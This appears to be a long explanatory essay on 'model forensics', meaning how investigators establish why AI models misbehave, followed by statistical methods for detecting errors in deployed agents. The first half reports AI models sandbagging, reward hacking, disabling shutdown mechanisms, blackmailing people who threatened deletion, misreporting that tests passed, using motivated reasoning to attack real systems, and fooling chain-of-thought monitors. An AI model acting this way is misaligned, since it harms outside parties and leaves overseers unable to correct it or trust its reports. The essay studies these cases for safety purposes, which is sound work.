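Any goal can explain any behaviour if we assume the model plans in a strange enough way, but a company whose model has just done something alarming still has to decide what to do. *Model Incrimination* (Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) presents a way to investigate such cases. The paper also calls this work *model forensics*, because it resembles using fingerprints and DNA to establish what happened at a crime scene.

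*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, by the same team, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was confused and removed the code to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. But if the model meant to stop the monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

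The team calls a bad action *misalignment* if the model knew it went against what the user wanted, and a *mistake* if the model did harm without realising it. By this definition, even the CoinRun agent's goal-directed misbehaviour would be a mistake, because the agent probably had no concept of what its developers wanted.

### Reading first, then testing

In the team's protocol, investigators first read the model's *chain of thought*, the text a reasoning model writes before it acts, to generate hypotheses about the cause. They then test these hypotheses, mostly by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again. Nobody can look up the true cause, so the standard of evidence is agreement among several independent experiments.

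In one investigation, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to make a small change to a software library. A checking program blocked the change because the library already contained many errors. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by getting its change through without fixing them. It violated its instructions in 13 per cent of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

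The investigators considered three hypotheses and worked out what each predicted.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids effort | It takes fewer shortcuts when there are fewer errors to fix | Confirmed |
| Kimi thinks it shouldn't fix the old errors | Asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises against fixing them | It never did |
| Kimi knows the user would object | After a shortcut, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss it | It did not |

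The first two tests are useful because the hypotheses predict different behaviour. A model that had misunderstood its instructions would have no obvious reason to take fewer shortcuts when it had less work to do.

The third test is weaker because Kimi may have suspected it was being tested, failed to understand the choice of review, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. The team concluded that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong.

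How much a negative result should reassure us depends on how often the test would expose a guilty model. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model knows it is doing wrong, and that an innocent model never fails the test. If the test exposes 90 per cent of guilty models, a negative result lowers the probability of guilt to

(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 per cent.

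If it exposes only 30 per cent of them, the probability falls only to 14.9 per cent.

### What the practice cases showed

Singh and colleagues built six environments in which models do something suspicious for unclear reasons. In one, DeepSeek R1 seemed to be *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it could, after reading documents about what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well on a maths test. Its chain of thought showed that it often took the documents as an instruction to underperform, which is a different motive from wanting to avoid those consequences. The team also found that reward hacking was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones, so the same kind of cheating can have different causes in different models.

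Another case involved behaviour that many people would approve of. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65 per cent of runs. It never added such a disclosure when the files contained mundane information instead.

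Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate from 65 to 35 per cent, about three times the drop from any other single change. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when the investigators removed several possible motives together. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden had almost no effect at first, but it lowered the rate from 18 to 13 per cent once the investigators had removed some stronger motives. Investigators who change one thing at a time can therefore miss a real cause.

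The recipient of the email also mattered. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, but in only 29 per cent of those to a reporter, 23 per cent of those to a regulator and 11 per cent of those to landlords. If it had been trying to get the surveillance stopped, it should have told the regulator more often. Singh and Kroiz concluded that the recipient's financial stake was part of the cause. The model's own explanations would not have revealed how much each motive mattered, because it endorsed many at once and ethics was not the one it cited most.

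Some results have more than one plausible explanation. When Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would improve another model's maths, it often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it risked doing this. The team took the change as a sign that the copying came from poor judgement rather than reward hacking. But a model that was cheating deliberately might also stop if it had to report on itself.

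The test setting can also create the behaviour that investigators want to explain. Kroiz and Singh warn that test environments can be contrived in many ways. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 18 per cent when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Investigators still have to explain the blackmail that remained.

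The blackmail experiment is one of ten cases the team lists to show that alarming behaviour often has a benign explanation. Some of these explanations are benign only compared with a plot against the developer. One is that Claude Mythos Preview took risks its users would not have accepted in order to complete their tasks. That is still goal-directed misbehaviour, and a clearer prompt may not fix it.

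UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tried a more systematic approach. It built environments in which it could independently vary 12 possible causes of unsanctioned behaviour, tested many combinations on several models, and used Bayesian statistics to estimate the effect of each cause. Six of the 12 were "strategic", chosen to test long-standing theories about why AI agents would turn against people's wishes.

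### The dispute over shutdown

Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies risks from AI, ran more than 100,000 trials to test whether thirteen models would allow themselves to be shut down. The models worked on simple problems and learned partway through that their machine was going to shut down. Several sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on working. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials in certain conditions, despite instructions not to interfere.

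The models may have resisted the shutdown to preserve themselves, or because training had taught them to finish tasks despite any obstacle. The instructions may also have left it unclear whether finishing the problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the last explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority over completing the problems, the model stopped resisting. The new wording made shutdown no less of a threat to the model's survival, so a strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance under both prompts. The result is good evidence that Gemini was confused about priorities.

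Palisade replied that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. It had also made the instructions more explicit, and some models, particularly Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3, still interfered with the shutdown. This is a fair reply, because a result for Gemini doesn't establish why other models resist. But Palisade's results don't show that those models wanted to survive, since they may have given too much weight to finishing the task.

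To test whether a model resists shutdown to complete its task or to keep running, investigators could announce the shutdown after the model has finished its last problem. Only the second motive would still give it a reason to resist.

Both sides accept that models disabled the shutdown mechanism and that the wording of the prompt affects how often they do it. Neither claims to have proved a survival instinct. They disagree mainly about how much of the behavior ambiguous instructions explain, and so about how worried we should be. Even if confusion explains every case, a model that avoids shutdown because of an unclear sentence has still behaved unsafely. Its developers would need to make it prioritize shutdown by default, since users won't always write perfect instructions.

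### Why doubtful cases count as ordinary errors

Palisade and DeepMind could rerun their experiments, but the researchers who scored reported cases of AI *scheming* in 2026 often lacked the full record of messages and files needed for an exact rerun. A scheming model pursues a goal of its own while hiding this from the people in charge. When the researchers were unsure whether a report described scheming or an ordinary error, they classed it as an ordinary error.

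This default makes sense if scheming is much rarer than ordinary error. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports describe real scheming and the rest describe ordinary errors. A reviewer who recognised 80 per cent of the real cases but mistook 10 per cent of the errors for scheming would label 135 reports as scheming, and 95 of those would be false alarms. A stricter reviewer who recognised only half of the real cases but mistook only 1 per cent of the errors for scheming would label about 35 reports as scheming, of which 25 would be real.

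The stricter reviewer also misses 25 real cases. A low count from such a study therefore can't show that scheming is rare, because a case classed as ordinary error may have been scheming that the reviewer lacked the evidence to identify.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration for METR and Redwood Research. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

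The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers, which would have been an obvious motive. The two motives would lead to different behaviour, because an agent that only wants the answers has little reason to study the scoring once it has found them.

The 700 agents may not be 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent's idea could have spread to many others. The number of agents involved shows how far the behaviour spread, but we can infer little from it about how many would have chosen to attack on their own.

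### What Anthropic's models believed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises had fictional targets, and the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In their chains of thought, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, so Anthropic said at first that they seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

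In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise signs of the real internet by showing separate copies of it the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent during the incident. A lack of ability therefore doesn't explain the mistake. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the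 original model's bias, because Anthropic asked the copies to judge each piece, while the original model often didn't address the question.

Anthropic then tested whether the model's stated belief was causing its actions. It reran Mythos 5 from shortly before a harmful decision and added evidence that the internet was real. In 88 per cent of these runs, the model wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11 per cent, but it went outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of runs. If it had been attacking only because it thought nobody could get hurt, the attacks should have become less common.

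When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original way of publishing the software. In 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model's false belief that the system was not live was therefore part of the cause, but the model also accepted a substantial risk that this belief was wrong.

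The two other models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The target was simulated | Only unambiguous evidence that it was real stopped the attack |
| Internal research model | The target was simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns |
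| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Signs that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less common |

The Opus 4.7 case comes closest to being a mistake. The real company had the same name as the model's fictional target, and the model wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. It behaved differently when it saw evidence against this assumption. Anthropic still calls the model reckless because it almost never questioned the assumption.

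The reruns suggest that the internal research model's apparently responsible decision to stop on its own was partly luck. When Anthropic told the model in another experiment that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it stopped every time within four turns of learning that its original target had gone offline. Part of the fix may therefore be giving agents a legitimate way to stop.

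Anthropic had a stake in what this investigation concluded about its models, and it has given METR access to conduct an independent one. But Anthropic's assessment acknowledges serious faults, and UK AISI found similar ones in Mythos 5 after a separate incident.

### How far to trust what a model says

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied that separate incident, also from July 2026. During an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and claimed that the developer was simulated.

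The investigators reran the model from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications to the notes it was working from that suggested or stated that the developer was a real outsider. With about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. Even when the notes also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

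Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in circumstances where their answers indicated that attacking would harm a real person. When the investigators asked instead whether the developer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though real projects often contain such a file. Another was that the date was 2026, although the model had come out in June of that year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. If the model had simply been incompetent, some of its errors should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made such arguments more often than less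 capable Anthropic models did, so the researchers concluded that it was engaging in "motivated reasoning", probably to complete its task.

Asking a model in advance how it would behave isn't reliable either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' choices in written dilemmas with their behaviour in programming tasks where one test contradicted the correct solution. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in 2 of 200 dilemmas but cheated in all 120 tasks. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas but cheated in 83 of the tasks. Across 21 combinations of model and pressure, the correlation between stated willingness to cheat and actual cheating was only 0.08.

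How the two models cheated matters for judging their motives. Kimi explained the problem with the test in 70 of its 83 cases and asked the team to correct it, so it would be hard to accuse it of trying to deceive anyone in those cases. Gemini never mentioned the problem, and in one task it reported that all the tests had passed.

A model can also learn to deny what it does. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and not to confess to them when asked. This shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks a behaviour, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

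Training can make the chain of thought less trustworthy too. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought at least twice, which affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model scored on how its reasoning looks may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic says it doesn't know how much this training changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

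The chain of thought is still useful. Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the AISI incident at all without it. It is a good source of hypotheses, and a confession in it deserves attention. But accepting a model's excuses is dangerous. Anthropic found that monitors which read the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

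### Reruns and internal measurements

Changing the prompt usually provides better evidence of a cause, because the investigators decide what changes. But an edit can have unintended effects. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning at 240 points and added one sentence. A neutral sentence that named no action changed the agent's preferred action in 9.6 per cent of cases. So if a meaningful edit changes the action in 12 per cent of cases, most of that effect may come from adding any sentence at all. Investigators therefore need to compare the results of a meaningful edit with those of a neutral one.

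The position of an edit also affects the result. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An investigator who tested only the first position might think that a reminder at the start of a task would be enough.

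Repeated runs show whether an action was typical, as they did for the research model that stopped its attack. However, reruns that begin partway through an incident include everything the model has already done, so they can show how it reacts after hours of attacking but not how often it would start an attack.

Investigators who start from the beginning need a simulated environment, which models may recognise. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the investigators can't tell whether these models have become safer or only better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra made the attempt in 32 per cent of runs, but it stated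 in 89 per cent that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it is unclear what it would do in a real exercise.

Internal measurements don't depend on what the model writes, but researchers have less experience interpreting them. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written explanations. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the tool's explanations described the environment as real. This may mean that the model had doubts it didn't express, but the tool can make things up, and Anthropic regards the evidence as weak.

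The tool also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as attempts to justify continuing. The model did argue in those answers that it was safe to continue, so the tool may only have summarised the text. To learn anything about motive, investigators would have to determine whether the model was looking for an excuse or sincerely believed its argument.

Agreement between methods is persuasive only if they don't share a weakness. A chain of thought and an answer to a follow-up question both come from the model under investigation, so a model that misleads investigators in one may do so in the other. An edited rerun that changes the model's actions is a more independent check on either.

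### Whether a model has motives

A deeper objection is that language models may not have motives in the way people do. A model might have a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another. One part of its network might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. Asking what the model "really" wanted would then be a bad question. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits much of this argument to the researcher Jack Lindsey.

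Singh and colleagues use "motive" in a limited sense, to mean a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many situations. Calling Kimi lazy in this sense implies that it will take shortcuts in other tasks that require a lot of effort, which investigators can test. Kimi can be lazy in this sense without feeling tired or disliking work.

This is a sensible answer, but the team's own distinction between misalignment and mistakes is still difficult to apply because it depends on what the model knew. When its notes contained enough clarifications, Mythos 5 said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked when it went back to work. Whether it "knew" about the harm while attacking may have no clear answer. Its developers can still find out which conditions make it attack, which changes stop it, and whether those changes work in new situations.

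## Detecting errors from their effects

People can investigate why a system acted badly only after someone notices that it did. Nobody at the shop watches the refund agent make its 20,000 decisions a day, so people will notice most of its errors only through their effects, if at all.

*Detection from effects* means discovering an error by noticing that what happened differs from what should have happened. This requires knowing what outcome to expect, observing the actual outcome, and having a reason to attribute the difference to the system. Suppose the shop's manager sees that refund payments have fallen by a tenth. She can't tell whether anything is wrong unless she knows how many valid claims came in. Even if she knows that the total is too low, the payment software may be at fault instead of the agent.

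### How people notice their own errors

In *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Sellen (1994) examined how people caught nearly 600 slips and mistakes that she collected in a diary study. Sometimes they noticed the error in the action itself, as when typists know without looking at the screen that they have hit the wrong key. Sometimes they noticed an unexpected result. In other cases the error prevented them from continuing, as when a door won't open because they are using the wrong key.

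*Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) lists Sellen's conditions for noticing a wrong result. People must expect some result, monitor their surroundings well enough to see the effect, and connect the surprise with their own action. The effect must also be perceptible.

Results matter most for detecting errors when the plan itself was wrong. Someone who makes tea instead of coffee can notice while doing it, because the action conflicts with the intention. Someone who boils the water before pouring it into the coffee machine is doing what they planned, so only the result can reveal the mistake. Even then, they may need help to see it. Blavier and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which operators easily caught their own slips but needed an outsider to spot errors of diagnosis. Other research suggests that people in this position settle on one interpretation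 of the situation and can't revise it.

People can catch most of their own errors when the conditions are right. Zapf et al. (1994), in *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design*, found that computer users in a field study detected 96.5 per cent of their errors, a higher rate than in laboratory experiments. A computer user usually sees the result of an action at once and knows what it should have been.

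A refund agent rarely has either advantage. It usually doesn't find out what happened to the customer. And if it has learned to aim for short conversations, a wrongful refusal produces the result it was aiming for, so it would have no mismatch to notice. The shop therefore has to define the expected outcome and check the actual one itself.

### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct method is to record every decision and compare it with what happens later. For example, the shop can count the refusals that a manager reverses after a complaint. This detects errors whatever their cause, since a misread date, a bad reward and a typing error in the instructions all lead to reversals.

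But the count includes only the refusals that customers dispute. If a customer gives up, the refusal stays on record as a correct decision. A payment on an invalid claim also stays on record as correct, because the person who got the money has no reason to complain. An agent that stopped wrongly refusing claims and started wrongly paying them would seem to have improved. The count of reverts by He and colleagues also missed errors that nobody reversed. A reversal doesn't always mean there was an error, because a manager may pay an invalid claim to keep a good customer.

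The shop also has to decide how long to wait. In training, a case counted as a success if it didn't reopen within a week, so a customer who came back on the tenth day made no difference to the score. A longer wait catches more errors, but later. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes a long delay in Bavaria. Hospitals had until the end of February to submit the previous year's results, and officials then compared each hospital's annual average with a national target. Up to a year and a half could pass between an event and any intervention, and the annual averages hid changes during the year.

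Part of this delay is avoidable. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), a paper on software for monitoring hospitals, warns that reducing each result to a yes or no after a fixed number of days can delay detection. If most reversals come within a week of the decision, a shop that counts them as they arrive can notice a sudden rise about three weeks earlier than one that waits 30 days to classify each case.

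### Checks without a known answer

Some outputs are recognizably wrong even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. DevelopSense, a software tester's blog, gives the example of a program that calculates cosines. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so an answer of 4.2 must be wrong. The blog credits the general point to Elaine Weyuker's paper *On Testing Nontestable Programs*. The shop could likewise check automatically that no refund exceeds the price the customer paid.

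*Metamorphic testing* compares a program's outputs with one another. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a program that classifies the sentiment of a text, where replacing a word with a synonym should not change the classification. The refund agent should make the same decision whether a date reads "03/04" or "3 April", so an agent that misreads 03/04 would fail this test. Similarly, reporting a fault a day earlier should never lead to a worse decision for the customer.

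Jang ran a check of this kind when he renamed the companies in crash reports and found that his model's answers changed. Kalai and colleagues used the simplest relation, that a question asked twice should get the same answer both times.

These tests take little effort because nobody has to work out the right answers. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests. They also offer an automated tool for such testing, and in *LLMORPH* (2026) they identify the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. All three models are now old, so the work is better evidence that testing on this scale is practical than of how often current models fail.

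The weakness of the method is consistent error. Suppose the agent errs on a share *p* of claims, and the correlation between its errors on a claim and on the altered copy is *c*. If both versions should get the same decision, the test exposes an error only when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

If the error rate is 1 per cent and errors are independent, exactly one answer is wrong in about 2 per cent of pairs. This falls to 0.2 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to zero if they always occur together. For example, an agent whose instructions say 14 days instead of 30 would refuse a claim made on day 20 in either date format, and so pass the test. An agent that refused every claim would pass all the tests suggested here.

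When the two decisions differ, the test doesn't show which is wrong. Sometimes neither is, because a synonym can slightly change a sentence's meaning. People may therefore still have to look at the failures.

### Releasing a system to some customers first

If reversals double in the week a new version of the agent takes over, the cause may be the new version, a bad batch of kettles from a supplier, or a more generous new manager. A *staged release* helps separate these explanations. The shop gives the new version a random 10 per cent of claims and leaves the rest to the old one. Both groups should have a similar mix of kettles, and if the managers don't know which version made a decision, they should treat both alike. A difference in reversal rates larger than chance would produce then points to the new version.

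How many claims this takes depends on the size of the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. If the old version has a reversal rate of 1 per cent and the new one 2 per cent, the number *n* of claims that the new version must handle satisfies

0.01 = 2.8 × √(0.02 × 0.98/*n* + 0.01 × 0.99/(9*n*)).

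This gives about 1,600 claims, which takes less than a day at 2,000 a day. If the new version's error rate is only 1.1 per cent, it must handle about 94,000 claims, which takes 47 days. The staged release limits the damage in the meantime. A version that errs on 2 per cent of claims instead of 1 makes 20 extra errors a day if it handles a tenth of the claims, compared with 200 if it handles all of them.

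The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, such as the wrong number of days in their instructions. It can also miss problems that arise only at full scale, for instance if the complaints department can handle 20 extra complaints a day but not 200.

Random assignment is essential because if the shop started the new version on simple claims, the version's error rate would look low just because the claims were simple. The study by He and colleagues did not randomly assign developers to use AI, so those who started using it early may have differed from the others in many ways.

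### Reports from users

User reports can reveal errors that nobody had thought to measure. In Austin, for example, complaints about how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses revealed a fault that a count of injuries would have missed.

What reports don't provide is an error rate. The number of reports is

decisions × error rate × share of errors that people report.

If complaints to the shop rise from 20 to 40 a week, the agent's error rate may have doubled, the number of claims may have doubled, or a newspaper article may have encouraged more customers to complain. The shop can check the number of claims, but it doesn't know what share of errors customers report.

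Public incident databases, which collect reports about many organisations' systems, also often omit how many decisions each system made, so ten reports about one product and two about another don't show which errs more often. A lack of reports isn't reassuring either if the people affected don't know what happened, as was the case for many of those Michigan accused of fraud using its MiDAS program.

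Reports about AI agents can be especially hard to trace. The owner of a system that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious software might well have recognised an attack, but would have had little reason to connect it with a language model in another company's exercise.

Reports are most useful for deciding what to measure. After a customer complains about a misread date, the shop can search its records for every claim with a date in that format and calculate how often the agent got those claims wrong.

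### Adding up the evidence as it arrives

A shop that tracks its reversals daily has to decide when a rise is more than chance. At a reversal rate of 1 per cent, 100 decisions lead to one reversal on average, but to three or more about 8 per cent of the time.

The simplest tool is the Shewhart chart, which compares the latest result or batch with a fixed limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out that it ignores all earlier results. It can therefore miss a small rise in errors that makes every batch slightly worse but pushes none over the limit.

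The *CUSUM* chart, short for cumulative sum, keeps the earlier evidence. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The chart starts at zero, and after each case it moves up or down by a weight:

new sum = max(0, old sum + weight).

The weight is the logarithm of how much more probable the result would be if the error rate had risen. Hubig and colleagues use this version for hospitals. To detect a rise in the shop's reversal rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the weights are

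reversal: ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693

no reversal: ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102.

While the reversal rate is 1 per cent, a typical run of 100 cases adds 0.693 for the one reversal and subtracts about 1.005 for the other 99 cases, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 2 per cent, a typical run of 50 cases adds 0.693 and subtracts only 0.497, a net gain of 0.196. If the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 5, it will sound after about 25.5 such runs, or roughly 1,280 cases, including some 26 reversals.

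The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of decisions, between the first error of a given kind and its discovery. Here it is about 1,280 decisions for both the agent and the clerk, which takes the agent an hour and a half and the clerk 16 working days. Xie and colleagues make the same point with a delay of 60 observations, which lasts two months if they come daily and one second if they come 60 times a second. About 13 of the 26 reversals would have happened without the fault, so it causes only about 13 extra errors before the alarm, whether the agent or the clerk makes the decisions.

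The figure of 1,280 is approximate because it ignores the fact that the sum can't fall below zero. A fuller calculation gives an average nearer 1,100. A formula in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an upper bound of about 1,900 on the average. When false alarms must be rare, no other method can do much better than CUSUM with the same information. Xie and colleagues review proofs of this for changes from one known distribution to another.

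A lower threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. With the threshold at 5 and no change in the error rate, the chart gives a false alarm about every 60,000 cases on average. That is about one every 750 working days for the clerk but one every three days for the agent, and staff might soon learn to ignore the agent's alarms. Raising the agent's threshold to 10.5 makes the average time between its false alarms about as long as the clerk's. The chart then needs about 2,700 cases to detect the doubled rate, but the agent still handles that many in only a little over three hours.

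A large volume of decisions lets an error spread far, but it also makes the error much easier to find. Hospitals often have too few cases for this. Hubig and colleagues' medium-sized hospital has 42 relevant patients a year, so it would need 30 years to reach 1,280 cases. The researchers set the threshold to suit each hospital's volume, but in their simulations most charts for small hospitals still failed to detect a real deterioration within a year.

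Small rises are harder to detect at any volume. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay grows as the harm from the change shrinks. At the shop, a chart designed to detect a rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent, with a threshold of 5, would need roughly 100,000 cases. The agent handles that many in five days, while the clerk takes about five years.

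A CUSUM chart can also raise an alarm when the agent is no worse than before. If the shop starts to sell more furniture, on which the agent has always made more errors, the overall error rate rises. Hubig and colleagues describe a *risk-adjusted* chart that allows for this by giving each case weights based on its usual error rate. Suppose the agent's error rate is 0.5 per cent on ordinary goods and 10 per cent on furniture, and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of error. A correct decision then subtracts 0.005 from the sum for ordinary goods and 0.095 for furniture, so a run of furniture claims with the usual number of errors won't set off the alarm. The shop may still want to know about the rise, because more of its customers are getting wrong decisions.

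### Checking all the time

The CUSUM above assumes that the shop knows which rise it is looking for. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) doesn't need this assumption, and it also lets the shop check the results as often as it likes.

An ordinary statistical test is designed to be run once, on a sample of fixed size. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a test with a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm stayed within that risk when run once but quickly exceeded it when they repeated it as new data came in.

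Their own method calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate before release and a lower bound on its error rate in use. The second bound is designed to hold at every moment at once. The alarm sounds when

lower bound in use > upper bound before release + tolerance.

If the agent's error rate before release was at most 1.2 per cent and the shop tolerates a rise of 0.5 points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound passes 1.7 per cent. The shop can limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm to, say, 5 per cent, however long it runs the test. This isn't possible with a CUSUM chart, which will eventually sound a false alarm by chance.

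The tolerance also prevents alarms about harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Only shifting the image consistently reduced accuracy, although to a human eye it is arguably the mildest distortion of those they tried.

With this guarantee, the test can be slow to detect a rise in the error rate, because it tracks the average since release. Suppose the agent errs on 1 per cent of claims for 100 days and then on 2 per cent. The average reaches 1.5 per cent only after another 100 days, by which time the agent has made 20,000 extra errors. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every point in time and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. But the shop then no longer has a limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm, only a minimum for the average time until one.

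### Using a model to check a model

All these charts need to know which decisions were wrong, and it is expensive to have people check them. A second language model can judge thousands of decisions cheaply, but it makes errors too. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few reliable answers with many from a model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

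error rate = judge's rate on unchecked cases + (true rate − judge's rate on checked cases).

Suppose the judge marks 3 per cent of 15,000 unchecked decisions as wrong. On 1,000 decisions that people have also checked, the judge marks 2.2 per cent as wrong and the people mark 1 per cent. The judge seems to overstate the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, so the estimate for the agent is 1.8 per cent.

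The estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, but a good judge makes it more precise. The full method gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate only weakly with the true answers. This matters for language models because the judge may miss the same errors as the agent.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, with questions from existing benchmarks. At each step the monitor received one question with a true answer and 15 without. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 for a method that used only the true answers. The choice of judge made a larger difference. The alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small Qwen model.

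The improvement is useful but modest. Even with the best judge, the alarm came about 4,000 questions after the harder ones began. The standard setting in these experiments also allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, which many companies would find too high. The experiment was a simulation, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a product with real users. The results are still a good argument for having people check at least a few cases, since in a test on images, a method that used no true answers failed to raise an alarm in the time available.

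Agents that work on long tasks are harder to monitor this way because they produce fewer outcomes. A coding agent that finishes 20 projects a day would take 64 days to produce the 1,280 results that the shop's refund agent produces in an hour and a half. A company could instead have a judge read the agent's reasoning as it works, which is faster but relies on the agent's account. In the Mythos 5 incident, such a judge would have accepted the model's justification, but a record of which outside computers had downloaded the software would not have depended on the model's reasoning or statements.

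### When the effect comes late

The calculation for the refund agent assumed that the shop learns of each reversal at once. Now suppose that it learns of a reversal only 30 working days after the decision, because customers take time to complain and managers take time to answer. For those 30 days the chart contains no trace of the fault. The agent makes about 6,000 extra errors in that time and the clerk makes 24. Each then makes another 13 or so before the alarm sounds. In general,

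extra errors = rise in error rate × (cases the chart needs + decisions per day × days of delay).

| Delay before the effect is visible | Extra errors by the agent | Extra errors by the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 |
| 1 day | 213 | 14 |
| 7 days | 1,413 | 18 |
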